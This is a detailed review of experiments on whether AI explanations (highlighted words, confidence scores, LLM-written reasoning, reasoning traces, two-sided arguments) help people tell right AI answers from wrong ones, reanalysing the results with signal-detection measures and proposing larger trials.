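### Hotel reviews and highlighted words

The AI was a simple classifier that was right about 87% of the time. Each condition had 80 online workers, who each judged 20 reviews after three practice reviews and could earn a bonus for right answers.

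| What people saw with the review | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| AI's verdict | 61.9% |
| Verdict and two similar reviews | 69.7% |
| Verdict and highlighted words | 72.5% |
| Verdict and a statement that the AI is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

Lai and Tan also measured how often people followed the AI. With highlighted words it was 78.7% of the time. Together with the accuracy, this gives the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F:

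0.87 × H + 0.13 × F = 0.787 (verdicts followed)

0.87 × H + 0.13 × (1 − F) = 0.725 (right decisions)

So people accepted about 79% of the right verdicts and 74% of the wrong ones, which gives a d′ of 0.18, with a margin of error of about 0.2, and a c of −0.73. Someone who followed 78.7% of the verdicts at random would have been right 71.2% of the time. People were right 72.5% of the time, so choosing which verdicts to follow added only about one point.

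Words highlighted at random did nearly as well. People who saw them followed the AI 73.4% of the time and were about 69% accurate, according to the later reanalysis by Guo and colleagues, which again gives a d′ of roughly 0.2. People followed right verdicts significantly more often than wrong ones in only two of the five conditions with a verdict, the one that stated the AI's accuracy and the one with random highlights.

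Lai and Tan infer that real highlights gave people valuable information, because people followed the AI more often with them (78.7% against 73.4%). If so, the information seems to have been that the AI was good at the job. Almost any claim about accuracy had a similar effect. When the researchers falsely told people that the AI was right about 50% of the time, no better than chance, people still did significantly better than those who saw only its verdict. Most of that effect disappeared when the message added that the AI was right 5 times out of 10.

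### When the AI has a smaller lead

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, pointed out that the AI was so much more accurate than people in the hotel task that anything that made people defer to it would improve their accuracy. They built a task with a smaller gap, in which people were right about 65% of the time and the AI 75%. Participants saw eight facts about a person from the 1994 US census, such as age, occupation and marital status, and judged whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. They also saw how common high incomes were among people with each attribute. After giving their own answer, participants saw the AI's and chose between the two.

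In the first experiment, with 72 people, some saw a confidence score showing how often the AI was right on similar cases. They switched to the AI's answer more often when the score was above 80%, whereas people who didn't see it switched about equally often at every confidence level. But the people who saw the score did not make more accurate decisions. People already mostly agreed with the AI when its confidence score was high. When the score was low, they were also unsure, and their own answers were still slightly worse than the AI's.

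The second experiment replaced the confidence figure with a bar chart of how much each fact had pushed the AI toward a high or a low income. People who saw the chart switched about as often whatever the AI's confidence, like those who had seen only its answer. An attentive reader could have got much the same warning from the chart as from the confidence figure, because the bars for each side nearly balance in an uncertain case.

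This is a weak negative result, because only nine people saw the charts. They made 360 judgments, about 90 of them on wrong answers, which is enough to detect a gain in d′ of about 0.6 but not a much smaller one. Zhang and colleagues also split their results by the AI's confidence instead of its correctness, so d′ can't be calculated from them.

Two larger projects followed in 2021. Bansal and colleagues asked people to judge sentiment and answer law-school admission test questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. People and AI together did better than either alone, but explanations did not improve their performance further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right.

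Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had people estimate apartment prices with a model whose workings were either visible or hidden. People who could see the workings were better at predicting the model's output, at least when it used few features, but worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes. The researchers suspected information overload. Participants named a price instead of accepting or rejecting one, so d′ doesn't apply, but the result suggests that seeing the workings made people worse at detecting errors, not just more deferential.

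### Professors and teachers

These results disagree largely because the AIs differ in how much more often they are right than wrong. Under the earlier formula for deference, accepting both right and wrong verdicts 10 points more often raises accuracy by 7.4 points with the hotel classifier and 5 points with the income model. The gain is only 1.4 points with an AI that is right on 8 cases out of 14, so accuracy on such a set is a fair guide to how well people tell right verdicts from wrong ones.

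In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024) asked 600 people whether 14 short online biographies belonged to professors or teachers. All six of the AI's mistakes fitted a stereotype. It called three female professors teachers and three male teachers professors.

Everyone saw the same verdicts, but the explanations came from two models. One highlighted words about the job, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten", and the other highlighted words associated with gender, such as pronouns and "husband". Accuracy was 59.5% without explanations, 56.9% with the job words highlighted and 58.0% with the gendered words highlighted. The differences were not significant. If people leaned neither toward accepting nor toward rejecting the verdicts, these accuracies correspond to d′ values of roughly 0.5, 0.35 and 0.4.

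The explanations changed which verdicts people rejected. People who saw gendered words overrode significantly more of the AI's correct verdicts than people who saw no explanation, but they did not clearly correct more of its wrong verdicts overall. Those who rated the AI least fair overrode 52% of its verdicts, and those who rated it fairest overrode 31%, but the two groups were equally good at choosing which to override.

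The outcome was nevertheless fairer by one measure. Without explanations, people mistook female professors for teachers 19.3 percentage points more often than they did male professors. With gendered words highlighted, the gap was 9.7 points, because people made more mistakes about men and fewer about women. With job words highlighted, the gap grew. The gendered explanations had mostly shifted errors from women to men, so someone who checked only the gap would be wrong to conclude that these explanations had helped people correct the AI's bias.

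### Prescriptions from GPT-4o

Medical students know more about prescribing than online workers know about fake reviews, so they have a better chance of catching a bad explanation. In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave 257 medical students 15 prescribing problems each. In one problem, students choose the preferred drug out of five for a 68-year-old man with high triglycerides and a past heart attack. GPT-4o's advice was right on 73.4% of the problems in the question bank, while the students got 61.7% right in a preliminary test.

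Half the students saw only the advice, and the other half also saw GPT-4o's reasoning. Each student divided 100 points among the five drugs before and after seeing the advice. "Accuracy" in this experiment means the share of points given to the right drug.

| | Advice only | Advice and explanation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 87.4% | 93.7% | +6.3 |
| AI wrong | 14.3% | 9.4% | −4.9 |

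With an AI that is right 73% of the time, the net gain is 3.3 points. If those two effects stayed the same, explanations would do net harm once the AI's accuracy fell below about 44%.

An earlier draft on Chapman University's website, *AI Transparency Paradox* by Khanna, Wang and colleagues, has different figures in its summary: a gain of 4.3 points when the AI is right, a loss of 4.6 when it is wrong and a net gain of 3.2. But weighted by the AI's accuracy, 4.3 and 4.6 give a net gain of 1.9. The 3.2 comes from another pair of estimates in the draft's results, 6.0 and 4.4. The later version's effects and net gain are consistent, so they are the ones to use.

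But the later version has its own arithmetic problem. It values the 3.3-point gain at $1.82 billion a year, based on 500 million diagnoses and $11,000 per error, but multiplying the three numbers gives about $182 billion.

The two rows of the table are not a hit rate and a correct-rejection rate. When the AI is wrong, a student can move points away from its answer and put them on another wrong drug. But the results for students who first disagreed with the AI allow a rough estimate. When the student was wrong and the AI was right, the points on the right drug are also the points on the AI's answer. When the student was right and the AI was wrong, the AI's answer got at most the points that the right drug didn't. Treating these shares as acceptance rates gives:

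| | On the AI's answer, AI right | On the AI's answer, AI wrong (at most) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 74.6% | 64.3% | 0.30 | −0.51 |
| Advice and explanation | 88.4% | 78.7% | 0.40 | −1.00 |

The true d′ could be higher in either row, and points are not equivalent to decisions. Still, the explanations seem to have made students much more willing to adopt the AI's answer, with no visible change in how well they told good advice from bad.

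Khanna and colleagues conclude that explanations impaired students' discernment, because explanations increased the size of students' revisions by 0.084 when the AI's advice was wrong and by 0.030 when it was right. But a student who already agrees with the AI has little to revise, and students agree more often with right advice. The size of a revision therefore depends on both the student's discernment and how far their initial answer was from the AI's.

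They also tested a common remedy, showing the AI's uncertainty. Some students saw a single recommendation, and others saw two options with probabilities, such as 70% for one drug and 30% for another. When the AI was wrong, explanations lowered performance by 3.1 points with the single recommendation and 6.6 points with the probabilities. Khanna and colleagues call this an amplification of the harm, but the standard errors (2.1 and 2.4 points) are too large to establish that the two effects differ. The results give no sign that the probabilities reduced the harm.

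They also propose showing explanations only when the AI is confident. This helps only if the AI is right more often when it is confident. When its confidence was above their cutoff, GPT-4o was right 74.4% of the time, barely more than its overall rate, so the cutoff would remove few of the misleading explanations.

### Biased models and skin disease

Jabbour and colleagues tested the strongest medical argument for explanations, that they let a doctor see when a model is using the wrong evidence. In their trial, published in *JAMA* in 2023, 457 clinicians diagnosed written cases of patients hospitalized with acute respiratory failure. The researchers had deliberately biased some of the models that supplied predictions. One of these models tended to diagnose heart failure in overweight patients, and its explanation highlighted body fat in the image.

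The explanation was therefore a good clue to the fault. Yet clinicians, who were 73% accurate without AI, lost 11.3 points of accuracy when they saw the biased predictions alone and 9.1 points when they also saw explanations, as Axios reported in *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023). The explanations recovered about a fifth of the loss, a statistically insignificant improvement. Jabbour says in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it communicates. Someone who doesn't know that the highlighting shows what drove the prediction will learn little from a highlighted patch of fat.

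The result is less bleak than its headlines suggest. With an unbiased model, accuracy rose by 2.9 points without explanations and by 4.4 with them. Biased predictions also did less harm when they were explained, whereas they should have done more if explanations had only made clinicians more deferential. The differences are small, and the trial scored diagnoses instead of acceptance, so it gives no d′. But the result doesn't fit the pattern of the prescribing experiment.

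In a study of skin disease, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed explanations written by a language model to lay people and primary care physicians. The explanations raised lay people's accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. The physicians benefited in both cases, as they would if the explanations helped them tell right answers from wrong. Both groups did worse on cases the AI got wrong if they saw its suggestion before forming their own view. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) dates the study's publication in *Nature Medicine* to August 2026.

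Novices may fare even worse. In a randomized trial with 111 beginning medical students, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026, *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*) found that misleading explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation. The students' confidence did not reliably separate their right answers from their wrong ones. A trial of this size could easily miss a modest benefit from correct explanations, so the imbalance between harm and benefit may be smaller than it looks.

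Expertise therefore seems to help, but it is unclear how much. In the prescribing experiment, explanations of wrong advice did the most harm to the more competent but less confident students, who lost 12.4 points. These students had more right answers to lose. However, competence did not significantly worsen the harm in the regression that tested for this.

### Wrong explanations for right answers

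All these experiments measure whether people accept the answer. An explanation can also leave people with a false belief even when the answer is right. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Don't be Fooled* with 160 people who learned to classify buildings by architectural style. One group worked alone, and the others had AI advice with no explanation, a correct explanation or an incorrect one.

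Incorrect explanations attached to the AI's correct advice led people to perform worse than they should have with that advice. They also did worse when they later classified buildings without help, and their accounts of how to tell the styles apart showed flawed reasoning.

The first effect suggests that readers use the quality of an explanation to judge the answer. This helps them tell right answers from wrong if bad explanations mostly accompany wrong answers, but it makes them reject good advice if bad explanations often accompany right ones. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* describes a related experiment by Morrison and colleagues, in which people identified birds. Example images that disagreed with the AI's suggestion were especially deceptive, perhaps because people decided whether to trust the AI by quickly checking whether the images matched its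 suggestion.

d′ doesn't measure the second effect. A student who accepts a right answer for a wrong reason scores a hit, then carries the wrong reason into the next case. This matters a great deal for doctors in training and for anyone who is supposed to take over when the AI fails, though it may not matter much for a reviewer who handles one answer.

### What the pooled results leave out

In the meta-analyses, explanations add little on average. According to Schoeffer and colleagues, the 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues implies that explanations did not significantly improve accuracy in most studies. The two analyses by Vaccaro and colleagues, described earlier, also show no clear benefit beyond deference.

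An average effect on accuracy is hard to interpret here, because the benefit of deference depends on which AI systems the researchers used. Only Berger and colleagues' reanalysis avoids this problem, because it separated discrimination from the criterion. It found no clear overall effect of explanations on either, which is a reason not to assume that explanations always make people more accepting of AI advice.

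Some experiments found a benefit. In an image task by Humer and colleagues, similar examples helped people identify wrong advice, while highlighted features had no significant effect. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* describes this result, but in its own experiment with 274 participants, neither features, examples, nor the two combined improved any form of reliance over plain advice. Vasconcelos and colleagues reduced overreliance with explanations that made checking easier, and Buçinca and colleagues reduced it by making people think before they saw or accepted the advice.

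Explanations have also helped people judge a model as a whole. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which explanations showed that a classifier told wolves from huskies by whether there was snow in the picture. Anyone can see that snow in the background doesn't make an animal a wolf, but few people can tell from a list of words in a hotel review, or from the weight a model gave to someone's age, that the verdict is wrong. That difference probably explains more of the mixed results than the choice of explanation method does.

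### An experiment that would settle it

Most of these studies used random assignment, so they can show that explanations changed what people did. They can rarely show whether people would have made the same decisions if something else had made them equally willing to agree with the advice. An experiment could test this directly by making people more or less willing to agree, without showing them explanations.

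Suppose practicing doctors review an AI's diagnoses of skin lesions, with laboratory results to settle who was right. Half the diagnoses are the AI's own mistakes. Every doctor knows the AI's accuracy on the set, so that an explanation can't work merely by suggesting competence. The doctors accept or reject each diagnosis, in five groups:

- Three groups see only the diagnosis. One earns the same for every right decision, one earns extra for accepting correct diagnoses, and one earns extra for rejecting wrong ones.
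- One group sees the diagnosis with its explanation and earns the same for every right decision.
- One group sees the diagnosis with an explanation taken from another patient who has the same diagnosis, and also earns the same for every right decision.

The first three groups trace the ROC curve for doctors without explanations. If the group with real explanations falls on that curve, a change in pay or instructions could have had the same effect as the explanations. If it falls above the curve, the explanations improved discrimination. The borrowed explanations serve the same purpose as Lai and Tan's random highlights. If they work as well as the real ones, the details about the particular patient aren't what helps. Afterward, all the doctors would diagnose new cases without the AI, to check for the lasting harm that Spitzer and colleagues found.

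Detecting a gain in d′ of 0.3 requires about 29 doctors per group, each judging 40 cases, or perhaps twice as many doctors to allow for similarity among each doctor's judgments. The experiment would cost more than a survey of online workers but is well within the range of an ordinary clinical study.

A partial answer could come sooner, with almost no extra work. Khanna and colleagues recorded how many points every student gave to every drug, including the one the AI recommended, in more than 500 cases of wrong advice with explanations and more than 500 without. Counting how often students chose the AI's drug when it was right and when it was wrong would replace the rough estimate above with an actual d′.

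## Studies of explanations written by language models

Unlike highlighted words, the reasons a language model writes for an answer can be true or false. Readers can compare them with the question, a source or each other, so written explanations should give reviewers more ways to catch an error than highlights and bar charts do. But language models write just as fluently when they are wrong, so written explanations could also make errors more convincing.

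### Checking claims with ChatGPT

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, ran an early test with 80 online workers. Each judged 20 claims, half of them true, which other people had written from Wikipedia articles with the aim of fooling readers. One group of 16 saw only the claims. Each of the other four groups also had one of these:

- ten passages from Wikipedia
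- a paragraph from ChatGPT with a verdict on the claim and the reasons for it
- two ChatGPT paragraphs, one arguing that the claim was true and one that it was false, with no overall verdict
- the passages and the single explanation together

ChatGPT worked from the same passages and judged 78% of the claims correctly. People who read its explanation were right 74% of the time, compared with 59% for those who saw only the claims. People who read the passages did about as well (73%) but took two and a half minutes per claim instead of one.

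The results look different when split by whether ChatGPT's verdict was right. For d′ and c in the table below, a judgment that matched ChatGPT's verdict counts as accepting it, even if the person never saw the verdict.

| What people saw | Accuracy, ChatGPT right | Accuracy, ChatGPT wrong | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | 0.25 | −0.15 |
| Passages | 79% | 54% | 0.91 | −0.35 |
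| Single explanation | 87% | 35% | 0.74 | −0.76 |
| Two opposing explanations | 73% | 56% | 0.76 | −0.23 |
| Passages and single explanation | 87% | 43% | 0.95 | −0.65 |

When ChatGPT was wrong, people did worse with its explanation than with no help. The opposing explanations removed this harm, but people also lost 14 points of accuracy on the claims ChatGPT had right. Compared with the single explanation, the opposing explanations made people less inclined to agree with ChatGPT (the criterion clearly moved) but no better at telling when it was right (d′ was almost the same).

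Each group made only about 70 judgments on claims that ChatGPT got wrong, so differences in d′ have a margin of error of about 0.5, which is too large to rank the four kinds of help. The table also doesn't show what ChatGPT's reasons added to its verdict, because no group saw the verdict alone.

When workers correctly rejected a single explanation, the most common reason in their comments (41%) was that ChatGPT had contradicted itself. For example, one true claim was that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and has a grave in New York. ChatGPT called this false, but then wrote that he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and has a grave in the Bronx.

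When people saw two opposing explanations, they mostly compared the strength of the arguments (42%) or noticed that both reached the same conclusion (27%). ChatGPT sometimes failed to argue for its assigned side, which revealed the answer. At other times it made up facts to support its side. For example, Joe Torre ranks fifth among baseball managers in career wins, but when ChatGPT had to support a claim that he ranks third, it wrote that he does. Readers without the passages could only compare one assertion with another.

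### Length and confidence

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people how likely a model's answer was to be correct. The 301 participants saw academic multiple-choice questions answered by GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2, or trivia questions answered by GPT-4o. Each person judged 40 answers.

When people read the models' ordinary explanations, their ratings separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.59 to 0.60, where 0.5 is guessing. The models' internal probabilities for their own answers had an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78. These figures correspond to a d′ of about 0.3 for the people and 1.0 for the models, under the usual assumption that scores for right and wrong answers follow normal curves of equal width. The models' probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were wrong, but the explanations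 conveyed little of it to readers.

A second experiment varied the stated confidence and length of the explanations. Each response began with a statement that the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure of its answer, followed by a long explanation (typically 64 to 115 words), a short one (24 to 34 words) or nothing more. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling which were right. The AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the opening statement alone.

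This is close to the comparison recommended earlier, between an explanation and a bare statement of the model's confidence, and the reasoning in the explanations added nothing. But the test put the explanations at a disadvantage. The researchers told the models how sure to sound, regardless of their real confidence, and this made the reasoning worse. Asked about two carts that collide and stick together, GPT-3.5 correctly answered that they then have the same velocity, but when told to sound unsure, it wrote that they might be moving in different directions.

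Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the judgments in which the stated confidence happened to match the model's internal confidence. In this subset, people told the model's right answers from its wrong ones better than they did with ordinary explanations, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate.

### Sources and contradictions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people answered eight yes-or-no style questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta. The questions came from books of surprising facts, and in a pilot, fewer than half of the people answered each one correctly. Theta answered half of the questions correctly. Its answers came with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither.

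For each question, the researchers asked ChatGPT to explain why the correct answer was correct and, separately, why the wrong answer was correct. The experiment comes close to the test proposed earlier, in which one model defends both right and wrong answers.

| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
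| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

The negative values of d′ come from the choice of questions. Most people's first guess to these questions was wrong, so a wrong answer from Theta often looked more plausible than a right one.

Explanations raised d′ by 0.17, with a margin of error of about 0.3, but clearly made people more willing to accept answers. Sources raised d′ by about 0.5 and barely changed that willingness. People rated the quality of the justification about equally whether the explanation supported a right answer (5.52 out of 7) or a wrong one (5.51).

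The benefit of sources was largest for people who opened them, and 189 of the 308 never did. When people opened at least one link, they accepted 82% of the right answers and 63% of the wrong ones, a d′ of about 0.6. When they had links and ignored them, d′ was about zero. People who open links may be more careful, which could explain part of this difference. The links were real and mostly accurate, which isn't true of every link an AI provides.

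Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, ChatGPT argued that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. People accepted 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83% of those with consistent ones. Three questions are little evidence for a general claim, but the result agrees with what Si and colleagues' workers wrote. Readers who know little about a subject can still notice a contradiction, though they will have fewer chances to do so as models become more consistent.

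### Reasoning traces and two-sided explanations

A reasoning trace gives a reader far more text to inspect than a short explanation does. Palod and colleagues compared traces with other explanations in their experiment on problems from engineering entrance exams. Each participant judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong. Four of the problems were the same for everyone, and the researchers drew the other four at random from a larger set.

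There were five groups of 25. One saw only the answer. Another also saw a one-sided justification, which a second DeepSeek model wrote to support the answer. A third saw the full reasoning trace, and a fourth saw a summary of it, which is closer to what OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show their users. The last group saw a two-sided explanation, with arguments for and against the answer.

| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
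|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| One-sided justification | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Trace summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided explanation improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong. They say that only that group accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than people who saw just the answer. But people who saw the trace summary also did both, by clear margins, and people who saw the full trace barely did. The full trace also had the highest d′, and people who saw it were right 60.4% of the time, the same as people who saw the two-sided explanation.

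The trace and the two-sided explanation differ mainly in the criterion, meaning how readily people accepted an answer after reading them. People who read the trace accepted about seven more of every 100 answers than people who read the two-sided explanation, whether the answers were right or wrong. Someone who worries more about accepting a wrong answer than rejecting a right one would therefore prefer the two-sided explanation, and someone with the opposite worry would prefer the trace.

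The groups are too small to support even this. A gain in d′ has a margin of error of about 0.5, so the largest gain in the table, 0.42 for the trace, could be zero. Detecting a real gain of 0.4 would take about 325 judgments of each kind per group. If the trace and the two-sided explanation really differ by 0.04, detecting that difference would take tens of thousands.

Participants also said how well they knew each problem. On problems they thought they couldn't solve, people were right 46.7% of the time with only the answer, 51.2% with the one-sided justification, 56.7% with the two-sided explanation, 57.0% with the summary of the trace and 58.9% with the trace itself. On problems they said they knew, people with no explanation did best, at 80.0%, and those with the two-sided explanation did worst, at 61.5%. These subgroups are even smaller, so the order could easily change if the experiment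 were repeated. But it makes sense that someone who already knows the solution would gain little from an argument against it.

### What readers find helpful

After each problem, Palod and colleagues asked whether the explanation had helped the participant understand how the AI reached its answer. The ratings bore little relation to how well people judged the answers:

| Explanation | Rated helpful | Judgments correct |
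|---|---|---|
| One-sided justification | 83.0% | 58.3% |
| Two-sided explanation | 72.4% | 60.4% |
| Trace summary | 64.0% | 56.2% |
| Full trace | 56.5% | 60.4% |

The trace is the only one of the four that the model wrote before answering, yet people found it the least helpful for understanding how the model reached its answer. They preferred a justification from a different model, which played no part in producing that answer.

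The ratings did provide weak evidence of whether an answer was right. People found about 62% of the traces for right answers helpful, compared with 51% of those for wrong answers (calculated from the published percentages). When they found a trace unhelpful, they accepted only 36% of the answers, and 67% of their judgments about whether the answers were right were correct. When they found a trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers, and only 56% of their judgments were correct.

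With two-sided explanations, the pattern reversed. People were right 64% of the time when they found the explanation helpful and 51% when they didn't. So a high rating can mean that an explanation helped the reader tell whether the answer was right, or that it removed the reader's doubts. A designer who collected only ratings would choose the one-sided justification and couldn't tell which of these had happened.

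### The Persuasion Paradox and its revision

In the original version of their paper, *The Persuasion Paradox*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) went further than anyone else by arguing that fluent explanations consistently make people more confident and more reliant on AI without reliably making them more accurate. The current version, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, no longer makes that claim. It is the source of the law-school results given earlier. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) dates the revision to 18 August 2026 and notes that the word "persuasion" no longer appears in the text.

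In the first of their three experiments, 27 students solved visual puzzles in which one picture is missing from a pattern of nine. They answered alone, then after seeing an AI's answer, then after seeing an explanation of it, which was either a paragraph or a heatmap. Their accuracy was 37.0% alone, 49.8% after the answer and 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence at the same three stages, on a five-point scale, was 3.66, 3.61 and 3.81. The answer made people more accurate but no more confident, and the explanation then raised their confidence without improving their accuracy. This is the clearest case of the paradox, but the group was small and the rise in confidence was modest.

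In the second experiment, 100 students were split into five groups. Each student solved ten puzzles, and the AI was right on six of them. With written explanations, students agreed with 84.2% of the AI's right answers, and when the AI was wrong, they picked the correct option 16.2% of the time. With the AI's probabilities for each option, those figures were 75.8% and 37.5%.

The first version of the paper reported highly significant differences in recovery. But it gave the same test statistic for recovery as for overall accuracy, and the test included students who had no AI and got only 24.6% of the puzzles right. In the revision, the differences in recovery between the four kinds of AI support fall just short of significance (p = 0.055).

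A more basic problem with the comparison is that the two groups saw answers from different systems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced the answers and explanations for one group, while a specialized image network produced the answers and probabilities for the other. The researchers also chose the ten puzzles separately for each group. Students who recovered less often may have faced more tempting mistakes, so the gap between 16.2% and 37.5% doesn't isolate the effect of the written explanations.

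The third experiment, on the law-school questions, found the opposite of the paradox. It had 80 students in four groups, and the AI, ChatGPT-5, was again right on 60% of the questions. Students who saw its written explanations got 72.5% right, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only its answers. The students who saw explanations also outscored the AI, a rare case of complementary performance.

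A student who rejected the AI's answer and then chose another wrong one doesn't count as having recovered, so the rates given earlier provide only a lower bound on d′. For students with explanations, that bound is 1.17. To match it, students who saw only the answers would have had to reject about 80% of the wrong answers, although they found the correct option in only 27.5% of those cases. That is unlikely, so the explanations probably improved discrimination by a lot.

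Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations worked here because a verbal argument is easier to use on a verbal problem than on a visual one. A reader can return to the passage and check whether the argument fits. The instructions to the models also differed. For the puzzles, the researchers asked Claude to explain the best choice. For the law-school questions, they asked ChatGPT-5 to comment briefly on each of the four options, so students also had arguments for or against the alternatives. This is similar to Miller's recommendation to give evidence on every option.

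Explanations written by experts, which were at most two sentences long, helped less. Students who read them agreed with 68.3% of the AI's right answers, answered correctly in 36.2% of the cases where the AI was wrong, and got 55.5% of the questions right overall. The result for ChatGPT-5's explanations is this group of studies' best evidence that prose can help reviewers, but it comes from only 20 students per group and four wrong AI answers.

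Ratings also matched accuracy better here than in the exam experiment. In both tasks, students gave the highest average ratings for understanding, clarity and trust to the kind of support that produced the highest accuracy. This was probabilities for the puzzles and ChatGPT-5's explanations for the law-school questions.

### Used cars and other recent tests

The used-car experiment, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, gives the most precise estimate of the effect of an ordinary written explanation. Half of the participants saw short explanations from GPT-5.1, which raised acceptance of correct verdicts from 69.9% to 74.6%. The explanations didn't clearly change how often participants rejected wrong verdicts (40.0% without explanations, 37.7% with them).

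These rates give a d′ of 0.27 without explanations and 0.35 with them. The gain of 0.08 has a margin of error of about 0.2, so the true gain is unlikely to be as large as the 0.4 that Palod and colleagues' participants showed with the full trace. GPT-5.1's explanations only interpreted photographs and specifications that participants could already see, and many people still couldn't say whether the price was fair.

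In other recent experiments, explanations also increased reliance more readily than accuracy. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared explanations of varying persuasiveness with a prediction alone. The explanations appeared to increase reliance but did not meaningfully improve average accuracy. People who read persuasive explanations made decisions more slowly, and fewer of them outperformed the AI.

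iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* describes a study of people screening entries to a social-impact competition. An AI's recommendations improved their decisions. Adding a written explanation made them follow the recommendations more but didn't improve their decisions.

Experts may use explanations differently. In the skin-disease study described earlier, physicians' diagnostic accuracy improved by 17.7% with explanations from a language model and 25.8% with the AI's prediction alone, according to DHInsights. The difference wasn't statistically significant. But with explanations, the physicians' confidence better matched whether they were right. That would matter in a clinic, where an unsure doctor can order another test.

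### Reading the results together

Three of these experiments compare an answer alone with the same kind of answer plus a one-sided explanation, and report acceptance of right and wrong answers separately. The table gives the changes, with approximate 95% margins of error:

| Task | Change in d′ | Change in c |
|---|---|---|
| Surprising facts | +0.17 ± 0.31 | −0.25 ± 0.16 |
| Exam problems | +0.28 ± 0.51 | −0.24 ± 0.25 |
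| Used-car prices | +0.08 ± 0.19 | −0.10 ± 0.09 |
| Average, weighted by precision | +0.12 ± 0.15 | −0.15 ± 0.08 |

The criterion fell in all three experiments, and the average fall is clear. The average rise in d′ is small and could be zero. The margins treat every judgment as independent, so they are too narrow, and experiments on such different tasks don't share one true effect. Still, the results in the table fit the view that a typical written explanation makes people more likely to accept an answer but does little to help them tell whether it's right. Cai and colleagues found much the same on average with AI reviewers.

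It doesn't show that explanations make discrimination worse. All three estimates are positive, and a gain of 0.2 would be worth having if explanations didn't also make people more willing to accept answers in general. Papers that describe explanations as merely persuasive often treat a nonsignificant change in the rejection of wrong answers as proof that nothing improved. But if people accept more right answers and no more wrong ones, they have become better at telling right answers from wrong. Most of the experiments were too small to establish whether this happened.

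The evidence on two-sided explanations is more consistent than the papers' conclusions suggest. Compared with one-sided explanations, they raised c by 0.53 in the claim-checking experiment and 0.23 in the exam experiment, but raised d′ by only 0.02 and 0.10. In the Google DeepMind study described earlier, raters who saw opposing explanations did no better than raters with no help. One-sided explanations push people toward accepting an answer, and two-sided ones seem mainly to cancel that push. This is useful where errors do serious harm, but a plain warning might have the same effect with less to read.

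The two designs differ slightly, though. Si and colleagues hid the verdict, so readers had to choose a side, while Palod and colleagues showed readers the answer before the arguments about it. Both designs depend on how hard the model argues for the side it judges to be wrong. Longer exchanges of criticism and debate, covered in the next section, have the same problem.

The law-school result is the exception. It may be due to chance, since it rests on four wrong answers, or it may reflect the task, in which readers had the whole argument in front of them and a comment on every option. The benefit of opening sources in Kim and colleagues' experiment points toward the second possibility, because there too people could check the answer against something other than the explanation. But used-car buyers also had photographs and specifications, so having the evidence in view isn't enough if people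 don't know how to judge it.

Reasoning traces remain the least studied of these formats, although millions of people now see them or their summaries. Traces may have done well partly because they preserve false starts and second thoughts, which a tidy summary removes, but nobody has tested this on reviewers. Their good results also may not last, because a trace can look hesitant for reasons unrelated to the answer, and DeepSeek R1 is well behind current models.

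### A trial large enough to rank them

A larger version of the exam experiment could settle most of these disputes. It would keep the five groups and add two. One would see the answer with the model's stated confidence, which is the second baseline recommended earlier. The other would see the answer with a warning that many answers are wrong, to test whether two-sided explanations do more than make people cautious.

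By the earlier formula, detecting a gain in d′ of 0.2 takes about 1,300 judgments of each kind per group. If each person made ten of each kind, that would require 130 people per group, or about 260 to allow for similarity among each person's judgments. Seven groups would need about 1,820 people. Palod and colleagues paid at most $5 for eight problems, and at that rate paying the participants would cost less than $23,000.

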